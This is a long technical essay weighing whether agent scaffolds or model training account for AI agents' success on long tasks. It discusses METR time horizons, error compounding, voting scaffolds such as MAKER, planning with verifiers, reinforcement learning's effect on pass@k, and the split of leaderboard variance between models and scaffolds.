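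A scaffold can therefore keep errors from compounding as much without making the model much better at any single step. If a model makes a mistake in 1% of its steps, and running tests lets the agent find and repair nine out of ten of them, the rate of unrepaired mistakes falls to 0.1% of steps. People who think scaffolds create abilities will credit the tests, while those who think the skill is in the weights will reply that the model still has to work out the repair, and that a better model would have made fewer mistakes.

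### Half-lives and falling hazard rates

METR's measurements offer a way to check whether real agents fail like this. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a fixed chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. Statisticians call the chance of failing in the next moment, given no failure so far, the hazard rate. A radioactive atom has a constant one, so its survival follows a half-life. An agent with a constant hazard rate would succeed at a task of length t with probability

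S(t) = 2^(−t/h),

where h, the half-life, is the same as METR's time horizon.

Under this model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has only a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The model also predicts that an agent will succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which has a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, that would be 19 minutes, and METR estimated 15. Ord took this rough fit as indirect evidence that the agents of early 2025 were not very good at recovering from their mistakes.

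People succeeded at long tasks more often than a constant hazard rate predicts. They had about even odds on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant rate would give them a 0.4% chance at 12 hours, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time. (Ord's essay gives 6.25% as the prediction for 12 hours, but that is the value for six.) This may be because people are better at repairing earlier mistakes. The figures also combine people of different ability, which could produce the same pattern.

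In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate for agents too. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, which we can write as

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^c).

If c is 1, this is Ord's original model. If c is below 1, the hazard rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found c below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. Putting those values into the formula gives the following chances of success:

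| Curve | A quarter of the 50% horizon | The 50% horizon | Four times the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard rate (c = 1) | 84% | 50% | 6% |
| AI agents (c = 0.6) | 74% | 50% | 20% |
| People (c = 0.37) | 66% | 50% | 31% |

Under the Weibull curve with c = 0.6, an agent is about three times as likely to succeed on tasks four times its horizon as under the half-life model, but less likely to succeed on short tasks. For an agent with a 40-hour horizon, the 99% horizon is about 35 minutes under the half-life model and two minutes under the Weibull curve. Nobody knows which estimate is closer to the truth. Ord reports that METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull and gives 99% horizons about 20 times as long. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, including very short ones.

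The falling hazard rate doesn't show that agents correct their own errors, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same curve, as Ord noted in 2025. Suppose half of the tasks have a half-life of one hour and half have a half-life of ten. The agent succeeds at 72% of one-hour tasks overall. A constant hazard rate would then give 26% at four hours, but the agent succeeds at 41% without recovering from any errors, because it still completes most of the easy tasks. Fithian's finding that 30-minute tasks are hardly harder than two-minute ones also suggests that the time a task takes a human is a poor measure of how many chances an agent has to fail.

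The value of c hardly changed as models improved. Newer agents had a lower hazard rate at every point in a task, by about the same factor. This gain came with new models, which supports the view that training sets the limit, but only weakly, because METR also picks and adjusts a scaffold for each model.

### Models that make more mistakes after seeing their own

These curves don't show why an agent fails. Sinha and colleagues studied whether one cause is that a mistake makes further mistakes more likely. They gave models a dictionary in which each five-letter word stood for a number between −99 and 99. On every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The prompt contained the plan and all the necessary knowledge, so the model could fail only in carrying out the plan.

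The first test covered seven open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without written reasoning. All except the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Even so, for the best of them, Qwen3-32B, the chance of a run with no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that would have taken 69 turns. The larger models lasted longer, although the task needed no extra knowledge. Combining several answers from a smaller model did not give the same improvement.

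Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. Either the growing length of the text or the errors in it could have caused this, so Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers to contain a chosen share of mistakes. When all the earlier answers were right, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect on turn 100. As the share of wrong answers rose, accuracy on that turn dropped. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, and larger models still showed it. Their explanation is that a language model learns to continue a text in a likely way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more mistakes. They also found the effect in agents on ALFWorld, WebShop and GAIA.

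Reasoning models did not show this effect. Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to think before answering did equally well on turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. The training may have taught them to produce correct answers rather than merely likely ones. Or the effect may be absent because the software leaves their earlier reasoning out of the prompt, so they work out each turn afresh.

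A scaffold can also reduce self-conditioning in a model that lacks this training. Self-conditioning decreased when Sinha and colleagues removed the earlier turns from the prompt, while telling the model to check its own answers did not fully solve the problem. Context management can therefore partly repair a fault that training also repairs, so the scaffold's contribution is real but perhaps temporary. Anthropic's resets similarly helped with context anxiety until a newer model no longer needed them. The benefit of removing earlier turns also depends on the task. The model here needs only the running total from the past, but an agent fixing software may need to know which repairs it has already tried.

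Sinha and colleagues also measured how many numbers a model could add in a single reply while getting at least 80% of the totals right. Without written reasoning, large models such as DeepSeek-V3 could add no more than six. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. The test used no agent loop, so these gains favour the view that skill at long tasks comes from training. The evidence is limited because addition is unusually simple, its steps can be done in any order, and a calculator would do it better.

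### How far METR's time horizons have moved

METR's estimates show how quickly horizons on its software tasks have grown since early 2025:

| Model | Date of METR's estimate | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | 59 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | About 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | About 5 hours |
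| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a working week |

METR changed its set of tasks during this period, so the rows are not strictly comparable. The recent figures are also much less certain than the early ones. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 of 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long and had often estimated how long people need for them instead of measuring it. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Kinniment and colleagues, who write in the title of their 20 November update that capabilities "are getting harder to measure", use a set with longer tasks. Faisal reports that the horizon has been doubling about every 3.6 months.

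The growth rate is better established than the time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026) added the uncertainty in human completion times to METR's calculation in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if the human times were all too high or all too low by as much as one person usually differs from another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

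Horizons on ordinary work may be far shorter than METR's results suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data from OpenAI and Google on how well agents do the companies' own research tasks. At 80% reliability, horizons extrapolated from METR's results were 33 times as long as the horizon on OpenAI's tasks and 41 times as long as the horizon on Google's. METR says its tasks are cleaner than most paid work. They have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and agents do worse on messier tasks.

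A later version of METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in the length of tasks models can complete mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. This counts against the idea that models are bound to fail on long tasks because errors compound. It mostly supports the view that training supplies the skill, since METR's scaffolds have stayed fairly simple while the models changed. The scaffold still matters, because a model can adapt to a failed test or an error message only if the scaffold passes it on.

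### A million moves without a mistake

The strongest evidence that a scaffold can stop errors from compounding comes from the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. A player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as needed and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks, the shortest solution takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves. In earlier experiments, leading models usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, which take only 31 or 63 moves, but failed almost completely with more.

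*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, November 2025) reports that a scaffold called MAKER solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a wrong move. MAKER used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that OpenAI had not trained to reason at length, and gave it no tools.

MAKER uses a separate set of model calls for every move. Each prompt contains the rules, a strategy for solving the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model has to output the next move and the resulting position, and the scaffold puts that position into the prompt for the following move. No call includes the earlier history, so the model has no old mistakes to imitate.

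The scaffold also repeats each call until one answer has k more votes than any other. Suppose there are only two competing answers, the right one with probability p and a wrong one with probability 1 − p, and that the votes are independent. If the right answer wins after w wrong votes, there must have been w + k right ones. A particular sequence of this kind has the probability

p^(w+k) × (1 − p)^w.

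Now swap every right vote in the sequence for a wrong one and the other way round. The wrong answer wins the new sequence, which has the probability

p^w × (1 − p)^(w+k).

Dividing one by the other gives (p/(1 − p))^k, whatever w is. Every way for the right answer to win has exactly one such mirror image, so this ratio is also the overall odds that the vote picks the right answer. Turning the odds into a probability gives

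1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

With p = 0.99, each extra vote in the required lead multiplies the odds by 99. For the whole puzzle, that makes the following difference:

| Required lead, k | Chance of a wrong move at one step | Chance of 1,048,575 correct moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | 1 in 100 | Practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | Practically zero |
| 3 | About 1 in 970,000 | 34% |
| 4 | About 1 in 96 million | 99% |

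Reaching a lead of four takes just about 4.1 votes per move on average, and the lead needed for a given chance of success grows only logarithmically with the number of moves. GPT-4.1 mini's error rate was lower than in this example, on the order of one in 1,000, so Meyerson and colleagues could use a lead of three.

This depends on small subtasks. With one move per call, most votes are correct at p = 0.99. If a single call had to produce 1,000 moves, it would get them all right only about once in 23,000 attempts, and the scaffold would have to generate a huge number of useless answers before enough matching ones turned up.

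MAKER also throws away any answer that is too long or in the wrong format. Answers of more than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, apparently because the model had got stuck repeating the same reasoning. Discarding such answers made little difference to the average error rate, but it reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

### When voting fails

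Voting works only if the right answer is more likely than any single wrong one. With two possible answers, the probability p that a single vote is right must therefore be above one half. At exactly one half, the result is a coin toss however large a lead the scaffold requires. Below one half, voting makes errors more likely. If p is 0.4, a vote that requires a lead of four picks the right answer only 16% of the time.

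This has to be true at every step, not just on average. The calculation above assumes the same p at every step, which was nearly right for the Towers of Hanoi. In two test runs on 10,000 randomly chosen moves, GPT-4.1 mini never got the same move wrong twice. But in the full puzzle, it erred unusually often on a few moves, for no obvious reason, and one of them took 18 rounds to settle.

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found a puzzle on which the method fails. In Checkers Jumping, two blocks of n pieces in a row have to change places by sliding and jumping, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. OpenAI's o4-mini made almost no errors on most of the moves. But with 12 or more pieces a side, it got a few moves wrong more than half of the time, usually in the same way. Extra votes on those moves only made the wrong answer more likely to win, and since each call received only the current position,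 no later call could detect the mistake. With 12 pieces a side, one such move is enough to ruin a run, even if the other 167 are easy.

Pushkin and Abbé's remedy is to have the model look ahead. When the votes for a move disagree, their scaffold has the model work out the next eight moves from both the current position and the previous one, then takes a vote among the moves in these sequences. A bad move often leads to a contradiction a few moves later, which gives the model a chance to revise it. On the puzzle with 12 pieces a side, o4-mini succeeded in 16% of runs with ordinary voting and 56% with this method. With 13 pieces a side, ordinary voting failed, while the new method succeeded in 76% of runs.

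Different models had trouble with different moves. A vote among several models might therefore help where repeated votes from one model do not, because different models would be less likely to make the same error. A developer also cannot judge a voting scaffold without knowing which model will run in it, since the same scaffold can make one model almost perfectly reliable and another more consistently wrong.

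### Who divides up the task

Meyerson and colleagues see their result as an alternative to building ever better models. They write that today's models have "just about all the raw intelligence needed" for far larger systems. On its face, the result supports the view that scaffolds create abilities, because the scaffold turned a small model that errs about once in 1,000 moves into a system that made a million in a row without error, with no calculator or search engine.

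But people supplied much of what the system needed. They made each subtask a single move, decided that the next call needed only the position of the disks, and wrote the strategy into every prompt. Meyerson and colleagues say they were testing execution, the ability to follow a plan, and not the insight needed to make one. Language models often suggest the same strategy when asked, so leaving it to the model might not have changed much. Dividing the task into steps was a larger contribution than supplying the strategy.

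A much simpler scaffold could also do the same job. Pushkin and Abbé cite a finding that models which fail to write out the moves of such a puzzle can write a short program that prints all of them. An agent with a shell could run that program and avoid the million calls. The weights already contained the knowledge of how to solve the puzzle, but the model lacked a reliable way to carry out the solution.

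The formula for voting fits the third view, that ability belongs to the model and scaffold together, better than the other two. The odds of a correct step are (p/(1 − p))^k, where the model and prompt determine p for a given way of dividing up the task, and the voting rule determines k. A model with odds of 99 to 1 and no voting will almost certainly fail a million-step task, and so will a model with odds of 1 to 1 and any amount of voting. It makes little sense here to ask which of the two supplied the ability, although it is still reasonable to ask which would be easier to improve.

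Few real tasks divide up as neatly as a puzzle. METR's example of a typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. Separate calls given only the current state would lose that knowledge. A scaffold also can't easily choose a repair by counting votes, since two good repairs may look nothing alike. Running tests is a more natural check. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) note in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, that models do not reliably correct their own reasoning without outside evidence like this.

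Chen and colleagues believe that the scaffold, not the model, often limits how long a task an agent can complete, but they say nobody has yet measured how much each contributes. The puzzle experiments cannot settle this, because people had already chosen the steps. Meyerson and colleagues have begun to have the model choose the steps too, with a version of MAKER in which some model calls propose ways to split up a problem and others vote on the proposals. They describe the first results, on multiplying large numbers, as promising.

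## Whether a scaffold can supply planning the model lacks

In the puzzle experiments with MAKER, people had already worked out the plan and the model only had to carry it out, which is a different skill from finding one. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) argues that language models can neither plan nor check plans by themselves, but are good at suggesting plans for other software to check. If that is right, then when an agent plans well, much of its success comes from its scaffold.

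### Proposing plans and checking them

The main evidence came from Blocksworld, a classic test in which a robot hand rearranges stacks of blocks, one block at a time. To put block A on block B when C is on top of A, the hand must first move C out of the way. A plan is a list of moves, and it is valid if every move is possible when its turn comes and the last one leaves the blocks in the required arrangement.

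GPT-4 gave a valid plan for 35% of 600 small Blocksworld problems when the prompt contained no solved example. Claude 3 Opus, the best of the six models tested, solved 59%. When the actions and relations had misleading names, no model solved more than one problem in 600. Renaming does not affect a conventional planning program, so Kambhampati and colleagues concluded that the models were recalling plans similar to ones in their training text.

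In one experiment, GPT-4 had to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points had the same colour. It did worse when asked to criticise its own answers, because it sometimes rejected a correct colouring and ended up with a wrong one.

Kambhampati and colleagues therefore proposed a scaffold, which they call LLM-Modulo, that runs a loop:

1. The model proposes a complete plan.
2. One or more verifiers test the plan against the rules of the task.
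3. If the plan fails, the scaffold adds the verifiers' objections to the prompt, and the model proposes another.

The verifier's objections can be as brief as "try again" or can list every error. With a standard plan-checking program as the verifier and up to 15 rounds, success rose to 82% on Blocksworld and 70% on Logistics, a test about delivering packages. The loop accepts only valid plans, but the model has to propose them. On the version of Blocksworld with misleading names, success reached only about 10% because the model seldom proposed anything close to a valid plan.

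The verifier in these tests contained the rules of Blocksworld but no plans. A conventional planning program can solve the problem from those rules alone, and Kambhampati and colleagues accept that it would do so with far less computation. They expect the loop to be more useful where people can write a program that checks solutions but have none that finds them. One example is planning a trip within a budget, where the loop improved results about sixfold.

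### The same kinds of puzzle with newer models

Newer models do much better without a verifier. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) wrote 360 new problems of eight types, including Blocksworld. Some of the new Blocksworld problems have 477 blocks, while the 2024 problems had at most five. The models had no tools. For comparison, Corrêa and colleagues ran Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planner that had won part of an international planning competition, for up to 30 minutes per problem.

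| System | Solved, normal names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

Gemini's written reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the eight problem types despite the random names, so memories of similar problems may have helped it there. But on the four types it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer problems with random names than with normal ones.

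*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tested whether models could find the shortest possible plans. Gemini 3 Pro found some for Blocksworld problems with over 100 blocks to place, while two conventional planners got no further than about 25. The planners had only 60 seconds per problem, which favours the model. Gemini found the shortest plan half as often when each tower contained two of the blocks it needed, because it could no longer treat the towers separately.

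Some models still depend heavily on familiar names. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026), renaming every relation in Blocksworld cut a model's success rate from 67.5% to 40%, although the puzzle stayed the same.

The claim that language models cannot plan was therefore fair for the models of early 2024, but not for language models in general. On Blocksworld with disguised names, training has since achieved far more than the verifier did. The 2024 loop solved about 10% of small problems, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 31 of 45 large ones without a loop. This favours the view that planning skill comes from training. But the newer models also write much more before they answer, sometimes over 60,000 tokens, so they may be doing some of the search that a scaffold used to organise within a single call. An outside check is still useful, since even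 the best model's plans failed on about a third of the problems.

### How far repeated attempts can go

The simplest search scaffold gives a model the same problem many times and keeps any answer that passes a check. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

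If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, it has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 250 attempts. Researchers use pass@k to mean the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

A correct answer among 250 is useful only if something can pick it out. Voting, which worked for MAKER's tiny steps, fails here, because any wrong answer that turns up more than 1% of the time will tend to beat the right one. The verifier also has to be strict. Suppose it accepts every right answer but also a share f of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right is then

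p / (p + (1 − p)f).

With p = 0.01 and f = 0.01, only about half of the accepted answers are right. Harder problems, where p is smaller, need an even stricter verifier.

If a model has no chance of solving a task in one attempt, more attempts won't help. In plain repeated sampling, the model produces every candidate answer and the scaffold only discards some of them. This fits the view that a scaffold draws out what training put in. But if the chance is small but not zero, the scaffold can reliably return a correct answer that users would otherwise almost never see.

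### Checking each step

Feedback during a task can achieve much more than repeating the whole task. Suppose a plan has ten steps, and the model gets each one right 1% of the time. A single attempt gets all ten right with probability 0.01¹⁰, or 1 in 10²⁰. At a thousand attempts a second, the first success would take about three billion years on average. If a verifier checks each step and the agent retries until it passes, each step takes 100 calls on average, and the whole plan takes about 1,000.

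A combination lock works in the same way. With ten dials of 100 positions each, it has 10²⁰ settings. But if each dial clicks when it reaches the right position, anyone can open the lock by trying at most 1,000 positions.

The lock also shows why it is hard to say whether the scaffold has created an ability or exposed one. Opening a lock that clicks takes no skill. If each step of the plan offers 100 options, random guessing matches the model's 1% success rate, so the success is due entirely to the checks. If each step offers a million options, random guessing with checks would take about ten million calls, while the model needs only 1,000, a search 10,000 times shorter. Even then, the search is feasible only with the checks. Replacing the model with a random guesser is an extreme form of comparing a new model with an older one in the same scaffold.

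The answer also depends on what information the verifier contains. A program can check whether a Blocksworld move is possible using only the rules. Checking whether the move leads towards the goal requires a good deal of information about the solution, and a verifier that can always do this already contains most of the plan. People who build a step-by-step verifier may therefore be doing the planning themselves. Often nobody can build one, because a step that looks sensible may turn out to be a dead end much later.

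Feedback can also supply facts that the next step needs. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) give the example of finding the nationality of a film's director in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* The agent has to search for the film to get the director's name, then use the name to search for the nationality. Unless the model already knows or guesses the name, an agent limited to one search per attempt will fail however many times it tries, but it may succeed in a single attempt if allowed two searches.

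### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

Search scaffolds have produced some of their most striking results in mathematics, where a program can score a candidate solution exactly. Kambhampati and colleagues cite FunSearch, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, as an example of their loop. A person writes a program that scores solutions and a simple starting program that produces them. The scaffold prompts a language model with some of the best programs so far, and the model writes a new version. The scaffold runs and scores this version, and stores it if it works, so later prompts can build on it.

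FunSearch made progress on the cap set problem. The problem is to choose as many points as possible from a grid with three positions along each of n dimensions, without any three lying on a line. Lines may wrap around the edges of the grid. In eight dimensions, the largest known set had 496 points until FunSearch found one with 512.

The score reflects partial progress. A program that finds 480 points doesn't break the record, but the scaffold can keep it for the model to improve. FunSearch typically needed about a million model outputs per problem, so the chance that any one output was a useful change could be very small.

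AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, applies the same idea to whole program files and uses stronger models. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best, which applies a 1969 method twice. On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result about three-quarters of the time and improved on it about a fifth of the time.

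DeepMind also tested the same models without the evolutionary part of the loop, giving them the original starting program every time instead of the best programs so far. The results on matrix multiplication and a sphere-packing problem were clearly worse, so the feedback contributed something that repeated attempts did not. The results were also worse when the researchers kept the loop but used only a small model.

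This supports the view that ability belongs to the model and scaffold together. Systems built since FunSearch also show that the model matters, because better models have helped them succeed with far fewer attempts. AlphaEvolve's developers reported that thousands of model outputs were enough, where FunSearch had used millions. ShinkaEvolve, a similar system that Sakana AI released in 2025, reached a record on a circle-packing problem after trying only about 150 programs. Better ways of choosing what to put in the prompt also helped, and these results do not show how much each improvement contributed.

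All these systems need fast, exact scoring. A person chooses the problem and writes the scoring program, and in mathematics writing that program is often much easier than solving the problem.

### When a team of agents helps

Another way to add planning is to divide a task among several agents. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

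- Independent agents work separately, and the scaffold joins their results without comparing them.
- In a centralised team, a coordinating agent hands out the work and reviews it.
- In a decentralised team, the agents discuss the task among themselves.
- A hybrid team has a coordinator and also lets the agents talk to one another.

The study covered nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks. Single agents and teams had the same tools and the same total computing budget. The changes below are relative to the single agent's success rate.

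| Benchmark | Single agent's success | Change with a team |
|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +57% to +81% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding information online) | 31.8% | −35% to +9% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | −11% to +6% |
| Terminal-Bench | 34.4% | −19% to +2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 52.2% | −15% to −2% |
| PlanCraft (making objects in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −70% to −39% |

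Across all six benchmarks, the average change was close to zero. Whether the work could be split up mattered most. In financial analysis, one agent could study news and regulation, another the company's filings and a third its operations, before a coordinator combined their findings. In PlanCraft, each step depends on the one before. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and made the wall. In a team, one agent researched the recipe, a second checked an inventory that every agent could already see, and a third did the actual work. Their messages to each other used tokens that a single agent could have spent on the task.

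Because the total computation was fixed, each agent in a team had less of it. The losses on PlanCraft show that splitting a fixed budget hurts performance on sequential work, but they don't show that a team with more computation would also fail. Kim and colleagues also estimate that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This threshold is a rough guide at best, since decentralised teams still did slightly better on Workbench, where single agents were well above it.

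Teams of agents may also need people to plan how they work together. *The Influence of Scaffolds on Coordination Scaling Laws in LLM Agents* describes tests in a cooking game that two agents play together. When the scaffold gave clear instructions on how to collaborate, larger models cooperated better than smaller ones. Without such instructions, models struggled to work out a method, and larger models no longer reliably did better. The people who wrote the scaffold had supplied a plan for cooperation that the models lacked.

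### Whether reinforcement learning extends a model's reach

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, like a search scaffold, relies on many attempts and an automatic check. Training then changes the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Researchers disagree about whether this gives a model new abilities, and their disagreement helps clarify what it means for an ability to be "already in the weights".

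*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested models on mathematics, programming and questions about images, before and after reinforcement learning. With one attempt per problem, the trained models did better. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On one mathematical benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. The researchers also read the base model's solutions to 25 problems that it rarely solved and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them, so lucky guesses do not explain the result.

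Yue and colleagues concluded that the training made models better at finding solutions already within their reach, but that the models lost some of the rarer ones. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a small later test, found the same pattern: pass@1 rose 2.1 percentage points, while pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. By contrast, training a small model on a stronger model's written solutions let it solve more problems even when it was allowed many attempts.

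Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why the hardest problems teach a model nothing. A common training method makes several attempts at a problem and gives each a reward rᵢ of 1 or 0. It then adjusts the weights according to

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / (σ + ε),

where r̄ is the average reward, σ is the spread of the rewards and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If every attempt fails, every rᵢ and r̄ are 0, so every Aᵢ is 0 and the model learns nothing from the reward. With p = 0.01 and eight attempts, this happens 92% of the time.

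As a remedy, Cai and colleagues showed the model a teacher's solutions to 20 problems at or just beyond its limit, then continued with reinforcement learning, and repeated this for three rounds. On average, pass@256 rose 9.8 percentage points above the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. This shows that the range of problems a model can solve can grow after its initial training, but the teacher's solutions added outside information, as a worked example in a prompt does.

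Other researchers question whether pass@k properly measures the range of problems a model can solve. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports that some problems a base model never solved in 256 attempts became solvable during ordinary reinforcement learning. The total number of solvable problems still fell, because the model lost the ability to solve others as training continued. A lower total therefore doesn't prove that the model has learned nothing new.

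Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, argue that getting better at single steps can amount to a new ability. If a model gets each of five steps right 30% of the time, it completes all five with probability 0.3⁵ = 0.0024. If training raises each step to 70%, the probability becomes 0.7⁵ = 0.168. In their experiments, models trained only on single operations in invented systems of algebra went on to solve problems that combined several. Wang and colleagues count a model as lacking an ability if it fails all 128 attempts, so the result depends partly on the number of attempts allowed. A model with a 0.0024 chance per attempt would succeed at least once in 128 attempts about 27% of the time, and in 1,000 attempts about 91% of the time.

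Experiments with agents give more support to the idea that training extends the range of problems a model can solve. Zhai and colleagues trained a small model to use a search tool, then gave it and its base model 64 attempts at each of 100 questions that needed one search to build on another. The trained agent solved 81 and the base model 77. The agent solved five questions that the base model missed and missed one that the base model solved, a split that chance alone could easily produce. *KARL* (2026) reports a larger effect. The best of two attempts by its trained agent beat the best of 16 by the base model, though 16 attempts are too few to find a base model's limit.

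In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that trained agents outperformed their base models on four benchmarks, at every number of attempts tested. But when both versions of one model faced the same situation partway through a task, the trained version chose the better next step less than half of the time. Its advantage came mainly after mistakes. When both versions started from the same errors in programming tasks, the trained version succeeded 38.5% of the time, compared with 22.9% for the base model. This advantage shrank, and sometimes disappeared, when the agent could take only a few turns. The training helps only if the agent has time to act on what went wrong, as is also true of a scaffold that reports a failed test.

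Zhu and colleagues also found that the base model assigned a fairly high probability to each of the trained agent's actions, but a far lower probability to the whole sequence than the trained model did. This shows how a model can be very unlikely to produce a sequence even when each step is fairly likely. These probabilities are for one exact text, and many other texts could complete the same task, so they do not measure the base model's chance of success.

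*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review of the debate, concludes that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on how close the base model already is to solving the task. Reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable at what it can already do, but it may produce new behaviour at the edge of the model's ability. Another review, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), notes that standard training cannot reach an output whose initial probability is exactly zero. But few outputs have a probability of exactly zero when a model picks tokens at random. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that, with an astronomical number of attempts, even choosing tokens blindly would eventually produce a correct solution.

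A definition of "already in the weights" therefore has to state how many attempts the model gets and what counts as an attempt. If the model gets 1,000 attempts at the whole task, a ten-step plan that it has a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of producing is not in the weights, and a scaffold that checks each step creates the ability to produce it. If the model gets 1,000 attempts at each step, the plan is almost certainly in the weights, and the same scaffold exposes it. Testing the steps is more informative for predicting what a future scaffold could do, because a model that never completes the whole task may do so once someone builds a verifier for the individual steps.

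## How much of an agent's score comes from the scaffold

The experiments on planning compared a few agents at a time, while public leaderboards list hundreds, each with its own pairing of model and scaffold. Researchers have used these leaderboards to estimate how much of the difference between agents comes from each part, but their answers conflict. In *Model or Scaffold?*, Bulut (2026) attributes 88% of the variation in agents' ability on Terminal-Bench 2.0 to their models and 8% to their scaffolds. *How good is your harness?*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reports that on the same benchmark, picking the best scaffold gains about as much as picking the best model.

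### Splitting a table of scores

Suppose two models attempt the same tasks in two scaffolds, with these invented success rates:

| | Plain scaffold | Elaborate scaffold | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Model B | 60% | 80% | 70% |
| Average | 55% | 65% | 60% |

The overall average is 60%. Model A averages 10 points less and model B 10 points more, so the model effects are −10 and +10. In the same way, the scaffold effects are −5 and +5. If these effects simply added up, model B would score 60 + 10 + 5 = 75% in the elaborate scaffold. It actually scores 80%. The extra 5 points are an interaction, the part of a score that comes from a particular pairing. If B(M, H) is the score of model M in scaffold H, then

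B(M, H) = average + effect of M + effect of H + interaction of M and H.

Every interaction in this table is either +5 or −5 points, because the elaborate scaffold raises model B's score by 20 points and doesn't change model A's.

Squaring each effect and averaging the squares over the four cells gives a variance of 100 for the models, 25 for the scaffolds and 25 for the interactions. These add up to 150, the variance of the four scores, so the models account for 67% of the variance, and the scaffolds and the interactions for 17% each.

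If each model is run only once in each scaffold, the measured interaction between model and scaffold also includes random variation between runs. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) separated the two in *MedicalHarness* by running each combination of five open models and five scaffolds three times on 107 medical tasks. Averaged over four kinds of task, the model accounted for 58% of the variance, the scaffold for 12%, their interaction for 12% and random variation between runs for 18%.

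### Bulut's analysis of two leaderboards

Leaderboards are harder to analyse than a planned experiment, because teams choose which pairings to submit. Bulut collected 166 runs of SWE-bench Verified, each covering all 500 tasks, and applied item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the test takers and the difficulty of the questions together. The chance p that an agent solves a task follows the formula

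ln(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty,

and an agent's ability is the sum of a model effect, a scaffold effect and an effect of the pair.

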